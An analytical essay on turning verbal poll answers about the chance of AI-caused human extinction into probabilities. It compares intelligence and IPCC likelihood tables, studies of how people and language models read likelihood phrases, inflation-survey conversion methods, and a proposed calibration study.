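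There is little evidence on how people's likelihood answers about AI relate to what they want done. Elsey and Moss found that people who rated extinction within 50 years as more likely, in words, were more inclined to support a pause on some AI research. In the 2018 survey, the percentages people typed for extinction from any cause correlated only weakly (0.18 to 0.19) with how much priority they wanted the government to give to preventing it. The two studies covered different risks and policies, so these results can't show whether words or percentages are the better guide to policy views. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people for a phrase, a percentage and their view on a policy, then check whether the phrase or the percentage better predicted that view.

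## Would an official table or a language model settle what the words mean?

An analyst who has only a poll's published results can't ask respondents what they meant by "somewhat likely", but could look for the phrase in an official *conversion table*. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have these tables, which assign a range of probabilities to each likelihood phrase. The analyst could also ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which will give a number for any phrase in seconds.

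Neither can settle what the words mean. The official tables differ from each other and from ordinary readers' interpretations, and none includes "somewhat likely". Language models come close to the average person's reading of common phrases, but we can't infer from an average what any one respondent meant.

### Three official tables

US intelligence analysts follow *ICD 203*, a directive that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) revised in January 2015. It requires them to express likelihood with one of two matching sets of phrases, with "likely" in one set and "probable" in the other. UK analysts use the Probability Yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). Its current version is in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*, published in March 2025. The IPCC has its own table for climate reports. The table below compares the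 UK ranges with the US and IPCC ranges, which Ho, Budescu and colleagues list in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015).

| Phrase | US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | – | – | under 1% |
| Almost no chance, or remote chance | 1–5% | above 0% to 5% | – |
| Very unlikely, or highly unlikely | 5–20% | 10–20% | under 10% |
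| Unlikely | 20–45% | 25–35% | under 33% |
| Realistic possibility | – | 40% to just under 50% | – |
| Roughly even chance, or about as likely as not | 45–55% | – | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–75% | over 66% |
| Very likely, or highly likely | 80–95% | 80–90% | over 90% |
| Almost certain, or virtually certain | 95–99% | 95% and above | over 99% |

The two intelligence tables nearly agree on "likely", but "unlikely" goes up to 45% in the US table and only 35% in the UK one. The UK ranges are approximate and, like Kent's, have gaps between them, so no phrase covers an estimate of 7%.

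The IPCC's ranges overlap on purpose. "Likely" covers everything above 66%, including chances that also count as "very likely". Wintle and colleagues point out that this isn't intuitive and that a reader could easily think "likely" stops at 90%.

The next table shows the narrowest phrase in each system that fits each chance. The first three chances are median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, from the superforecasters, the experts and Rethink Priorities' sample of US adults.

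| Chance | US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | no phrase | remote chance | exceptionally unlikely |
| 3% | almost no chance | remote chance | very unlikely |
| 15% | very unlikely | highly unlikely | unlikely |
| 40% | unlikely | realistic possibility | about as likely as not |
| 92% | very likely | no phrase | very likely |

A 40% chance is "improbable" in a US report and "about as likely as not" in a climate report. The US table also has no term for chances below 1%, where many superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI.

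"Realistic possibility" is the oddest entry. PHIA says its terms and ranges match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible, but the median answer in Kucharski's quiz was 60%, well above the official range. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because PHIA has in mind readers who see the phrase in context, which the quiz didn't provide. Still, a range less than 10 points wide is a strange choice for the phrase people disagreed about most. An older table from the UK's Defence Intelligence, which Ho and colleagues reproduce, assigned it 25–50%.

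### Do readers follow a table?

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's table on sentences from its reports, such as a prediction that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent. Some participants got no guidance, some could consult the table separately, and some saw the range inside the sentence. According to Wintle and colleagues, participants' best estimates fell within the official range 21% of the time without guidance, 19% with the separate table and 30% with the range in the sentence. Across the study, the average best estimate was 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely", so participants as a group barely distinguished the two.

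Budescu's team later surveyed more than 11,000 people in 24 countries, a larger sample than before, to compare giving the numerical ranges in a separate table with giving them in the sentence itself. Putting the numbers in the sentence raised consistency with the IPCC's table from 27% to 40%. Wintle and colleagues report that participants clicked on the link to the separate table only one time in eight.

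These studies also found that people's readings varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Similarly, a person who thinks AI catastrophe is a silly idea may read a lower number into "likely" than someone who worries about it.

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the US table. They showed 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Each person saw the sentences in one of four formats and gave lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the reports' authors had in mind.

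The main measure was how far a participant's range overlapped with the official one. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, so the overlap is 53%. This measure penalizes narrow ranges. Someone who answered 10–15% would be entirely inside the official range but score only 33%. The results therefore also include a simpler measure, the share of best estimates that fell inside the official range.

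| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the mouse is over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Printing the range in brackets within the sentence clearly helped, but almost a fifth of the best estimates still fell outside it. The link to the table did little, partly because only 47% of the people who had it ever clicked on it. Those who did opened the table for an average of two of the eight sentences, and their overlap was still only 44%.

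Participants disagreed more about negative phrases than positive ones. The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 points for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". The lower answers on many poll scales are also negative, so respondents may disagree more about what "not very likely" means than about what "somewhat likely" means.

Without any guidance, Wintle's participants agreed with the US table far more often than Budescu's agreed with the IPCC's (59% against 21%). The two studies used different sentences and people, but differences between the tables probably explain much of the gap. The US ranges don't overlap and are closer to what most people mean. For example, "very likely" starts at 80% in the US table and at 90% in the IPCC's.

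### Building a table from ordinary usage

Committees wrote most official tables without testing how readers understood the phrases. Ho and colleagues instead used two methods to find the ranges that best fitted the numbers people gave.

The *peak-value method* needs only one number per person for each phrase:

1. Ask many people for their best estimate of what each phrase means on its own.
2. Count how many people gave each number for each phrase.
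3. Put the boundary between two neighboring phrases where their counts are equal.

Suppose more people give 10% for "very unlikely" than for "unlikely", more give 20% for "unlikely" than for "very unlikely", and equal numbers give 15% for each. The boundary between the two phrases is then 15%.

The *membership-function method* also takes into account how vague a phrase is for each person. Ho and colleagues asked for a lowest value *L*, a best estimate *B* and a highest value *U*, and drew a triangular membership function through them. Its height at a probability *p* is:

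- (*p* − *L*) / (*B* − *L*) when *p* is between *L* and *B*
- (*U* − *p*) / (*U* − *B*) when *p* is between *B* and *U*
- 0 everywhere else

If someone thinks "unlikely" means 10–40%, with a best estimate of 20%, their triangle has a height of 1 at 20% and 0.5 at both 15% and 30%. The researchers averaged everyone's triangles for each phrase and set the boundaries between neighboring phrases where their averages crossed.

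They applied both methods to the answers of roughly 340 Americans from the multi-country climate survey:

| Phrase | IPCC's table | Peak-value method | Membership-function method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Likely | over 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Very likely | over 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |

They then checked the new ranges against British and Australian participants' readings of the IPCC's sentences. Between 40% and 50% of best estimates fell inside the new ranges, depending on the method and the country. Only 25% to 27% fell inside the IPCC's own ranges, even though participants could consult the IPCC's table as they read. The new ranges are an improvement, but at least half of the best estimates still fell outside them.

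This scale has only four phrases and no middle option, so it is probably the closest existing match to a four-answer poll scale. But the methods had to assign every probability to one of the four phrases, so "likely" starts at 40% or 45%. Few people would call a 45% chance "likely" if they could say "about even" instead.

In their second study, Ho and colleagues built a table for seven levels of likelihood from the answers of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested it on 27 British ones. Their membership-function table matched 79% of the British analysts' readings, compared with 58% for the peak-value table, 56% for the British Defence Intelligence table of the time and 53% for the US one. For most phrases between the extremes, the British analysts' readings were closer to the US table than to the British one.

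These samples are small, and the advantage depends on which phrases the table includes. When Ho and colleagues dropped the two most extreme phrases, the US table matched 81% of the readings and the membership-function table 79%.

The ranges depend on the list of phrases too. "Very likely" was 75–100% in the four-phrase climate table but 80–90% in the longer table for analysts, where "almost certain" covered the top of the scale. Ho and colleagues conclude that no universal table exists and recommend making one for each use. To follow that advice, a pollster would need a table built from the exact answer phrases in the poll and tested on people like the respondents. Nobody seems to have made one for a poll on AI catastrophe.

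### Why a table can't tell us what a respondent meant

A conversion table works when a writer agrees to use it. If a US intelligence report calls an attack "very likely", the reader can look up the phrase and find 80–95%, because the analysts had to choose their words from the same table. In its standards, PHIA similarly tells UK analysts to use the Yardstick and to explain any other likelihood wording.

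A poll respondent hasn't agreed to use the definitions in any of these tables and has probably never seen them. An analyst who converts "very likely" with the US table gets 80–95%, and one who uses the IPCC's gets 90–100%, even though the respondent's belief is the same.

Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts, whose job involves these tables, express uncertainty in a wide variety of ways and may use some phrases differently from the official definitions. The public's usage probably doesn't match those definitions any more closely.

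Of the four answers in the Yahoo/YouGov poll, only "very likely" appears in any of the three official tables. An analyst could treat "somewhat likely" as "likely" and "not very likely" as "unlikely", but that assumes "somewhat" and "very" make no difference.

### Printing the numbers beside the answers

Future polls could avoid much of this by showing respondents the numbers. An answer might read "unlikely (10–30%)", as in Kestin and Soares. Wintle's results suggest that this would help, because putting numbers in brackets was the only format that substantially improved agreement. However, her participants were interpreting someone else's phrase, while poll respondents choose their own.

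Some respondents would still have to choose between the word and the number. Suppose a poll used the US ranges, and a respondent would naturally call a 10% chance of catastrophe "unlikely". That estimate falls under "very unlikely (5–20%)", not "unlikely (20–45%)". The poll measures what it was designed to measure only if respondents go by the number. If they go by the word, the printed range makes a wrong answer look precise. Asking a small group to explain their choices before the main poll would show how often respondents go by the word.

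The choice of ranges could also influence the answers, as Public First's list of options may have done. A scale whose lowest answer is "under 5%" suggests that smaller numbers aren't worth distinguishing. For extinction, a pollster would need several ranges below 1%, but no official table has more than one.

How the pollster writes the range may also matter. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which people gave numbers closer to 50% when a range was written as "<33%" than when it was written as "0–33%". This suggests printing both ends of the range.

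People who dislike attaching numbers to vague beliefs may get used to it. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added numbers to its phrases from 2004 to 2011, as in "*very unlikely* (1/10)". Staff resisted at first, partly because the numbers might look like the result of a scientific calculation, but came to accept them. Poll respondents have only a minute or two to adjust, so some may skip the question or pick a range at random.

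None of this helps with finished polls, and adding ranges would make new results harder to compare with old ones. A pollster could deal with the second problem by showing the ranges to a random half of the sample. Comparing the two halves' answers would show how much the ranges changed people's choices.

### Asking a language model

Unlike an official table, a language model will convert any phrase, including "somewhat likely". Its answers are quite close to people's for the phrases researchers have tested.

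In August 2026, Petridis and colleagues published a test of 19 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times to give each of 11 likelihood phrases a number from 0 to 100. On average, the models put the phrases in the same order as people do and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

The models and people differed most on "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. The models' average is close to the higher of the two common human readings, around 50%.

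The models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people for the remaining phrases, both positive and negative. Some of the gap may be due to the human figures, which come from Mosteller and Youtz's 1990 collection. The models' numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96%, which is closer to Kucharski's newer total (92%) than to Mosteller and Youtz's (85%). Either people now use these words differently or his volunteers differ from the people in the older studies.

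Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model was consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked separately what number that phrase meant. GPT-5.5's second number was 4.5 percentage points from the original on average. Four small models missed by more than 26 points, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers to the same phrase more consistent, but it increased the differences between models. It also produced some strange mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing. An analyst using a small model should read some of its explanations before trusting its numbers.

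### The statement can change the number

Including the event in the question creates another problem. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people and 10 models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely Sonia thinks rain is, not how likely it really is. Most models did well when the statements couldn't be checked, such as whether someone's boss has two pets.

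The researchers then used trivia statements that were plainly true or false. The right number shouldn't depend on whether the statement is true, because the question is about what the speaker believes. But the six best models gave numbers 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference.

A model that converts "AI will likely destroy humanity" might therefore give a number that partly reflects what its training data contains about AI risk. Belem and colleagues tested facts with known answers, using models that are now more than two years old, so it is unknown whether this happens with disputed forecasts. An analyst could check by asking the same model to convert the same phrase for several predictions.

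Giving the model only the phrase would avoid the problem. But people seem to use likelihood phrases differently for rare or terrible events, and the model couldn't adjust for that if its prompt left out the event.

A more recent paper, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), reports a far larger gap between a model and people, with a value for "very likely" of 35.5% for GPT-4o and 85.3% for people. The 35.5% measures how far to trust GPT-4o when it calls its own answer "very likely", not what number it would give if asked what a poll respondent means by the phrase. Duan, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer science questions using likelihood phrases, then calculated which value for each phrase best predicted whether its answers were correct.

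The same method gives "likely" a value of 0% for GPT-4o, compared with 65.5% for people. GPT-4o probably used the word too rarely in that test for the estimate to be reliable, since a value of 0% would mean it was wrong every time it said "likely".

### Why a good average isn't enough

Belem and colleagues scored each answer by the percentage of people who had given the same number, to the nearest 5 points. On statements that were impossible to check, the average person scored 17.6% and Gemini, the best model, scored 25.4%. Always giving the most common human answer would have scored 27.6%. Gemini was therefore better than another person at predicting what number a randomly chosen person meant, but it was still wrong about three times out of four.

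No model could do much better from the phrase alone. Suppose 100 respondents answer "somewhat likely", half meaning 20% and half meaning 60%. Their answers are identical, so even an ideal model would convert them all to 40%. That gives the correct mean for the group but is wrong by 20 points for every person in it. It also implies that nobody puts the chance above 50%, when half of them do.

Asking the model many times doesn't reproduce the variation among people's answers. Belem and colleagues found that the models' answers were much more concentrated than people's. Even if an analyst adjusted a model's settings until its answers varied as much as a human sample's, those answers wouldn't correspond to particular respondents.

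An analyst could instead ask the model for a range of human readings, such as the values that the middle 80% of people would give. The analyst could check the reply for "likely" against Kucharski's data, but there is hardly any data for "somewhat likely". The model's answers are therefore hardest to verify for the phrases where an analyst most needs them.

Models are more useful when respondents have written something in their own words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5's ratings of how certain 100 short answers sounded with ratings made by hand using a fixed conversion table. The two sets had a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. A model could probably sort thousands of written comments about AI risk in the same way. If a respondent ticked "somewhat likely" and added "I'd be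 amazed, but you never know", the comment would be good evidence for a low number. But the published results of the AI polls contain only the share of respondents who chose each answer, not any comments.

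## Can a poll's verbal answers be turned into a distribution of probabilities?

They can, but the result depends mostly on assumptions that can't be checked with the poll's data. For the Politico/Public First poll about the risk that AI could destroy humanity, plausible assumptions put the public's mean estimate anywhere from 28% to 67%, and a different reading of the answers lowers it to 7%. A more reliable estimate requires more than the published share of respondents who chose each answer. The most useful addition would be a sample of people who answer the same question in both words and numbers.

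| Method | What it needs besides the shares | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One number per answer | A number for each answer | The people who chose an answer average that number |
| One range per answer | A lowest and highest value for each answer | Their average is somewhere in the range |
| Random draws | Measured numbers for each phrase | Respondents' estimates vary as other people's readings of the phrase do |
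| Ordered-response model | Cut-points and a shape for the distribution of beliefs | Both are right, and people share the cut-points |
| Calibration sample | People who answered in both words and numbers | Poll respondents who chose an answer have similar estimates to the people in the sample who chose it |

### One number or one range per answer

The table assigns illustrative numbers to the Politico answers. "Significant" and "moderate" get the same numbers because they describe the size of a risk, and studies of likelihood phrases offer little guidance on what probability either word implies.

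| Answer | Share | Number | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 95% | 85–99% |
| Significant | 20% | 50% | 20–80% |
| Moderate | 26% | 50% | 20–80% |
| Small | 15% | 5% | 0.1–20% |
| None | 7% | 0% | 0–1% |

The shares add up to 85% because about 15% gave no answer. To get the mean, multiply each number by its share, add up the results and divide by 85:

(17 × 95 + 20 × 50 + 26 × 50 + 15 × 5 + 7 × 0) ÷ 85 = 46.9%

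Using the bottom of every range gives an average of 27.8%, and using the top gives 66.7%. These bounds hold even if a few respondents' estimates fall outside the ranges, as long as the average estimate for each answer is inside its range.

The median could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. If people who said "moderate" have lower estimates than people who said "significant", the median respondent is someone who said "moderate". An analyst who assumes "moderate" means 20–60% can therefore narrow the median to the same range.

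Most of the uncertainty comes from the two middle answers, which account for 32 of the 39 points between the lower and upper bounds. The split between "small" and "none", which only Sputnik reports, hardly matters, because moving everyone from one of these answers to the other would change the mean by less than a point. Giving "significant" and "moderate" different numbers also changes little. Using 65% and 35%, for example, lowers the mean to 45.9%.

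Dividing by 85 assumes that those who didn't answer are like those who did. If the people who didn't answer could have any estimate from 0 to 100%, the bounds widen to 24% and 72%. Sampling error is much smaller. The Express Tribune gives the poll's margin of error as 2.2 percentage points, and if the numbers in the table were correct, the mean would be accurate to within about 1.5 points.

The bounds are reliable only if the ranges are, and the ranges are based on the assumption that every answer is a statement about likelihood. The next table shows how the mean changes if "significant" and "moderate" also reflect how bad the outcome would be.

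| Reading of the answers | Almost certain | Significant | Moderate | Small | None | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All describe likelihood | 95% | 50% | 50% | 5% | 0% | 47% |
| The middle answers combine likelihood and severity | 95% | 10% | 2% | 0.1% | 0% | 22% |
| Also, "almost certain" means only that AI *could* destroy humanity | 20% | 10% | 2% | 0.1% | 0% | 7% |

In the second row, the 17% who said "almost certain" contribute 19 of the 22 points. If some of them were joking or clicking at random, the mean would be too high, and we can't tell from the published results how many were.

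Economists have long used a version of the one-number method for inflation surveys. They give each answer a fixed weight, such as 1 for "prices will rise faster than at present" and −1 for "prices will go down", and publish the total as a "balance". Łyziak (2010) warns in *Measurement of perceived and expected inflation* against treating this balance as the inflation rate people expect, because the same answers can imply very different rates in a country with high inflation and one with low inflation. Fixed numbers for likelihood phrases have a similar weakness, because one person may use the same phrase differently for different events, as Manski (2017) notes in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*.

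### Drawing numbers at random

Giving everyone who chose an answer the same number hides their disagreement. An analyst can restore some of it with a simulation. For each respondent who said "likely", a computer picks a random participant from a dataset such as Kucharski's and uses the number that participant gave for "likely". It does the same for every other answer, calculates the mean and median, and then repeats the process thousands of times.

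Drawing a random number for each person's answer produces a realistic-looking spread of estimates, but it can make the mean look far more certain than it is. Suppose 400 people in a poll say an event is "likely" and 600 say it is "unlikely". With Kucharski's averages, the mean is about 40%. If the numbers for both phrases have a standard deviation of 10 points, 95% of the simulated means will be within about 0.6 points of 40%, because high and low draws cancel out across 1,000 people.

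The errors cancel out in the simulation, and they would in reality too if poll respondents used the words as Kucharski's volunteers did. But if everyone uses "likely" for lower probabilities when the subject is extinction, the errors all go in the same direction and don't cancel out. Running the simulation more times can't reveal this.

A more cautious simulation picks one participant per run and uses that person's numbers for all 1,000 respondents. This is possible with Kucharski's data because participants gave numbers for all 19 phrases. The simulated means vary by about 14 points either way. That is probably too pessimistic, since the whole public is unlikely to share one volunteer's unusual interpretation of the phrases. The right margin is between 0.6 and 14 points, and the data on phrases alone aren't enough to narrow that range.

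Random draws also ignore how common different beliefs are. Suppose 900 people think the chance of a catastrophe is 1% and 100 think it is 10%. Everyone in the 10% group calls the risk "small", while the 1% group splits evenly between "small" and "none". Of the 550 people who say "small", 450 mean 1%, and the average across all 550 is 2.6%. A quiz participant who saw the word "small" by itself might reasonably say 10%. Using that number would make the estimate for these 550 people almost four times too high, even though nobody misused the word.

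### Working back from answers to beliefs

An *ordered-response model* starts from beliefs instead of words. It supposes that each respondent has a probability estimate and that cut-points divide the scale from 0 to 100% into one section per answer. Let *F*(*x*) be the fraction of respondents whose estimate is *x* or lower, and number the answers from the least likely to the most likely. If *c*ₖ is the cut-point at the top of answer *k*, then:

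share choosing answer *k* = *F*(*c*ₖ) − *F*(*c*ₖ₋₁)

The share of people who choose an answer is the share who put the chance at or below the top of that answer's range, minus the share who put it at or below the bottom. For example, suppose 56.5% of people put the chance at 50% or lower, and 25.9% put it at 20% or lower. If people call anything above 20% and up to 50% "moderate", then 56.5 − 25.9 = 30.6% will choose that answer. For the lowest answer, nothing is subtracted.

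That is the share of the Politico respondents who said "moderate", leaving out those who gave no answer. But an analyst has to work in the opposite direction, from the shares to *F*, and other cut-points fit the same shares equally well:

| Answer | Share of those who answered | Cut-points A | Cut-points B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | under 1% | under 0.1% |
| Small | 17.6% | 1–20% | 0.1–1% |
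| Moderate | 30.6% | 20–50% | 1–5% |
| Significant | 23.5% | 50–85% | 5–50% |
| Almost certain | 20.0% | over 85% | over 50% |
| **Median estimate** | | 20–50% | 1–5% |
| **Mean estimate** | | 35–59% | 12–33% |

The shares fit A and B equally well because they fit any smooth distribution of beliefs. For any such *F*, the formula reproduces the poll exactly if the lowest cut-point is set where 8.2% of people are below it, the next where 25.9% are below it, and so on. If the cut-points are unknown, the shares alone can't rule out a public that is nearly sure of catastrophe or one that puts the risk at one in a thousand.

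Income surveys print the boundaries of their categories on the form, as in "$50,000 to $75,000". *Robust Estimation of Polychoric Correlation for Complex Survey Designs* (2026) contrasts such categories with subjective ones, whose boundaries don't correspond to anything outside the respondent's head. For subjective answers, researchers usually assume that the underlying attitude follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This assumption works for studying whether two attitudes go together, but it can't turn an answer into a percentage, because the 0 and the 1 are arbitrary.

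An analyst who assumes a bell curve and knows two of the cut-points can get a percentage. Probabilities stop at 0 and 100% while a bell curve never ends, so the first step is to convert each probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which have no limits. Suppose the cut-points on either side of "moderate" are 20% and 50%:

1. In log-odds, 20% is −1.39 and 50% is 0.
2. On a standard bell curve, 25.9% of people are below −0.65 and 56.5% are below 0.16.
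3. A gap of 0.81 standard deviations therefore equals 1.39 units of log-odds, so one standard deviation is 1.71 units.
4. The center of the curve is 0.16 standard deviations below 0, at −0.28. Converted back, this gives a median estimate of 43%.

The same curve implies two other cut-points, with people saying there is no risk whenever they put the chance below about 7%, and "almost certain" whenever they put it above 76%. Few people with an estimate of 6% are likely to say there is no risk of AI destroying humanity. Either beliefs don't follow this bell curve or the assumed cut-points are wrong, so the 43% figure is not very reliable.

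The problem is worse if cut-points differ between people. Landymore reports that 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, and that "almost certain" was about equally common in both groups. If everyone used the words alike, the numbers in the first table would make the Harris voters' mean about 4.5 points higher. But the two groups could have identical beliefs. If many people in both groups put the chance at 15%, and Harris voters tend to call that "moderate" while Trump voters tend to call it "small", the difference in vocabulary could explain the whole gap.

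### How economists convert answers about inflation

Central banks have faced the same problem for decades, because many consumer surveys ask about future prices in words. The best-known solution is a method the economists John Carlson and Michael Parkin published in 1975 for surveys with three answers: prices will go up, stay the same or fall. It is an ordered-response model with two cut-points, −*l* and +*l*. People say "stay the same" if the inflation they expect is between these points, too close to zero to matter to them. The model assumes that everyone has the same *l* and that expectations follow a bell curve.

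Suppose 60% say "up", 30% say "the same" and 10% say "fall". On a standard bell curve, the 40% who didn't say "up" are below *a* = −0.25, and the 10% who said "fall" are below *b* = −1.28. The average expected inflation is then:

average = −*l* × (*a* + *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*) = 1.49 × *l*

The answers thus give expected inflation only as a multiple of the unknown *l*. If *l* is 1 percentage point, people expect inflation of about 1.5%, and if *l* is 2 points, about 3%. Carlson and Parkin chose *l* by assuming that people are right on average over the long run. If the converted answers averaged 1.5 × *l* over many years in which actual inflation averaged 3%, *l* would have to be 2 points.

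This step, matching the public's average estimate to the actual record, has no equivalent for human extinction. The only record available to a living analyst contains no extinctions, so every answer would come to mean 0%. Methods that use regression to estimate a number for each answer have the same problem, because they also need a long series of actual inflation figures.

Some surveys avoid the assumption by giving respondents a reference point. The European Commission's survey asks whether prices will rise faster than at present, rise at the same rate, rise more slowly, stay the same or fall. According to Łyziak, these five answers are just enough to calculate the average expectation, the spread of expectations and two intervals like *l*, all as multiples of the inflation people perceive now. A pollster could similarly ask whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than some event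 with a known probability, though the choice of event would probably influence the answers.

The method's assumptions are wrong even for inflation. In *Quantifying survey expectations*, Lahiri and Zhao (2015) found strong evidence in the University of Michigan's household data that the thresholds change over time, differ between households and are not symmetric around zero. They also rejected the assumption that people are right on average. In *On the accuracy of the probability method for quantifying beliefs about inflation*, Maag used a Swedish survey that asks for both words and numbers, and found that the verbal answers did not even follow the expected order.

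The formula can also give perverse results. In the example above, suppose a further 10% of people switch from "the same" to "fall". They have lowered their expectations, yet the estimated average rises from 1.49 × *l* to 1.86 × *l*. With fewer people in the middle, the formula produces a wider spread of opinions, which pushes the 60% who said "up" further above zero. The formula cannot be used at all if nobody says "fall", because a bell curve always puts some people in its tail. Łyziak's solution is to use a triangular distribution, which has a definite minimum and maximum.

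The shape of the distribution seems to make little difference for inflation estimates. *A critical re-examination of the Carlson–Parkin method* (Lolić and Sorić, 2018) tested 2,688 versions of the method and found that changing the distribution improved its forecasts only slightly. The method's other assumptions mattered more. The shape probably matters more for extinction, because answers that cluster at 0%, 1% and 50% don't form a bell curve.

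Despite these failures, the method is useful for tracking changes. Maag found that the converted figures were highly correlated with the average of the numbers people gave. Łyziak converted the same survey answers for 27 European Union countries and the euro area in four different ways. The highest and lowest results differed by 0.86 percentage points on average, about a third of the expected inflation rate. But the results rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.95.

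If a pollster asked the same question about AI every year, converting the answers to probabilities could show whether worry was growing, and do so more reliably than it could show the size of the average estimate. But the answers could also change because people's cut-points (the probabilities at which they switch from one verbal answer to the next) had changed, even if their beliefs hadn't. Someone who hears about AI risk every week might start to call a 5% chance "significant" without having changed their estimate.

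### Estimating each person's cut-points

Researchers can use a survey to find the cut-points instead of guessing them. For inflation, *Quantifying Inflation Expectations with the Carlson-Parkin Method* (Henzel and Wollmershäuser, 2006) used a survey to determine the equivalent of *l*, so it did not need to assume that people are right on average. A pollster could ask AI poll respondents directly for the lowest chance they would call "somewhat likely". But people may not know, and their answer to an abstract question about words could differ from the rule they follow when they pick an answer in the poll.

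Researchers can use *anchoring vignettes* to infer the rule people follow when they choose an answer. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in 2004 to compare survey answers between countries. Respondents rate their own situation and those of several fictional people on the same scale. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in the ratings of the fictional people show differences in how respondents use the scale. In the researchers' best-known example, people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico rated theirs, but the order reversed after the researchers corrected for differences in how the two groups used the scale.

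For an AI poll, the vignettes could describe an asteroid large enough to kill everyone. In one version, respondents would read that astronomers have calculated 1,000 equally likely paths for the asteroid and that it hits the Earth in 10 of them. They would then say how likely it is that the asteroid will destroy humanity. Other versions would change only the number of hits. The table shows how two invented respondents, Lena and Tom, might answer on the Yahoo/YouGov scale.

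| Paths that hit the Earth | Lena | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Not likely at all | Not very likely |
| 10 in 1,000 | Not likely at all | Somewhat likely |
| 50 in 1,000 | Not very likely | Somewhat likely |
| 200 in 1,000 | Somewhat likely | Very likely |
| 500 in 1,000 | Very likely | Very likely |

If Lena and Tom both say that AI is "somewhat likely" to destroy humanity, Lena's estimate should be between 5% and 50%, and Tom's between 0.1% and 20%. More vignettes would narrow these ranges.

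The asteroid is a better comparison than a coin or a spinner because the outcome is just as bad as extinction from AI, so severity should affect both answers similarly. But the method works only if people use the same cut-points for both questions, and they might not. The vignette includes the odds, so people may calculate their answer, whereas they have to rely on intuition for the question about AI. Some people may also distrust the astronomers. The question about AI should come first so that the asteroid's odds don't influence people's answers to it.

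With enough vignettes, a statistician can fit a *hierarchical ordered probit* model, an ordered-response model in which cut-points vary with characteristics such as age, education and party. Lahiri and Zhao used this kind of model to generalize Carlson and Parkin's method, and their estimates matched numbers from the same households more closely than the original method's did. Zhao (2021), in *Uncertainty and Disagreement of Inflation Expectations*, used a similar model to estimate people's average expectation, uncertainty and disagreement from verbal answers. A pollster could use these models on an AI poll, but they require each respondent's answers, which a reader with only the published shares doesn't have.

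### A small calibration study for an AI poll

A calibration sample avoids having to assume cut-points or a bell curve. Its members answer the question in words and in numbers, and the analyst looks at which numbers go with each answer. If *G*ₖ(*x*) is the fraction of people choosing answer *k* in the sample who gave *x* or less, the estimated distribution for a larger poll is:

*F*(*x*) = sum over all answers of (share choosing *k* in the poll) × *G*ₖ(*x*)

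For example, a poll might find that 40% of respondents say "likely" and 60% say "unlikely". If 10% of the "likely" group and 90% of the "unlikely" group in the sample gave a probability of 30% or less, then an estimated 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 90% = 58% of the public put the chance at 30% or less.

Respondents in the poll and the calibration study have to be the same kind of people, answering the same question at about the same time. If an alarming event raised everyone's estimates after the calibration study, the people who still said "unlikely" would probably have higher estimates than before, and the old *G*ₖ would not reflect the increase.

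A study could work as follows:

1. The pollster asks how likely it is that AI will cause the death of all or nearly all humans by 2100, with the four Yahoo/YouGov answers. The same question in numbers uses identical wording for the event.
2. It recruits 1,600 US adults in the way it would for an ordinary poll, and randomly assigns them to four groups of 400. Two groups answer in words first and two in numbers first. In each pair, one group gives a percentage, with decimals allowed, and the other fills in "a 1-in-X chance".
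3. Several minutes of unrelated questions separate the two formats, so that people are less likely just to translate their earlier answer.
4. Everyone then answers a question in both formats about an ordinary event, such as losing their job in the next 12 months, followed by the asteroid vignettes.
5. The pollster repeats the AI questions with 400 of the participants two weeks later.

Each group of 400 is large enough for a useful average. If the numbers within each answer have a standard deviation of 20 points, the mean from a percentage group would be accurate to within about 2 points. Averages for single answers would be less accurate, because if 14% chose "not likely at all", as in the Yahoo/YouGov poll, that would be only 56 people in a group of 400.

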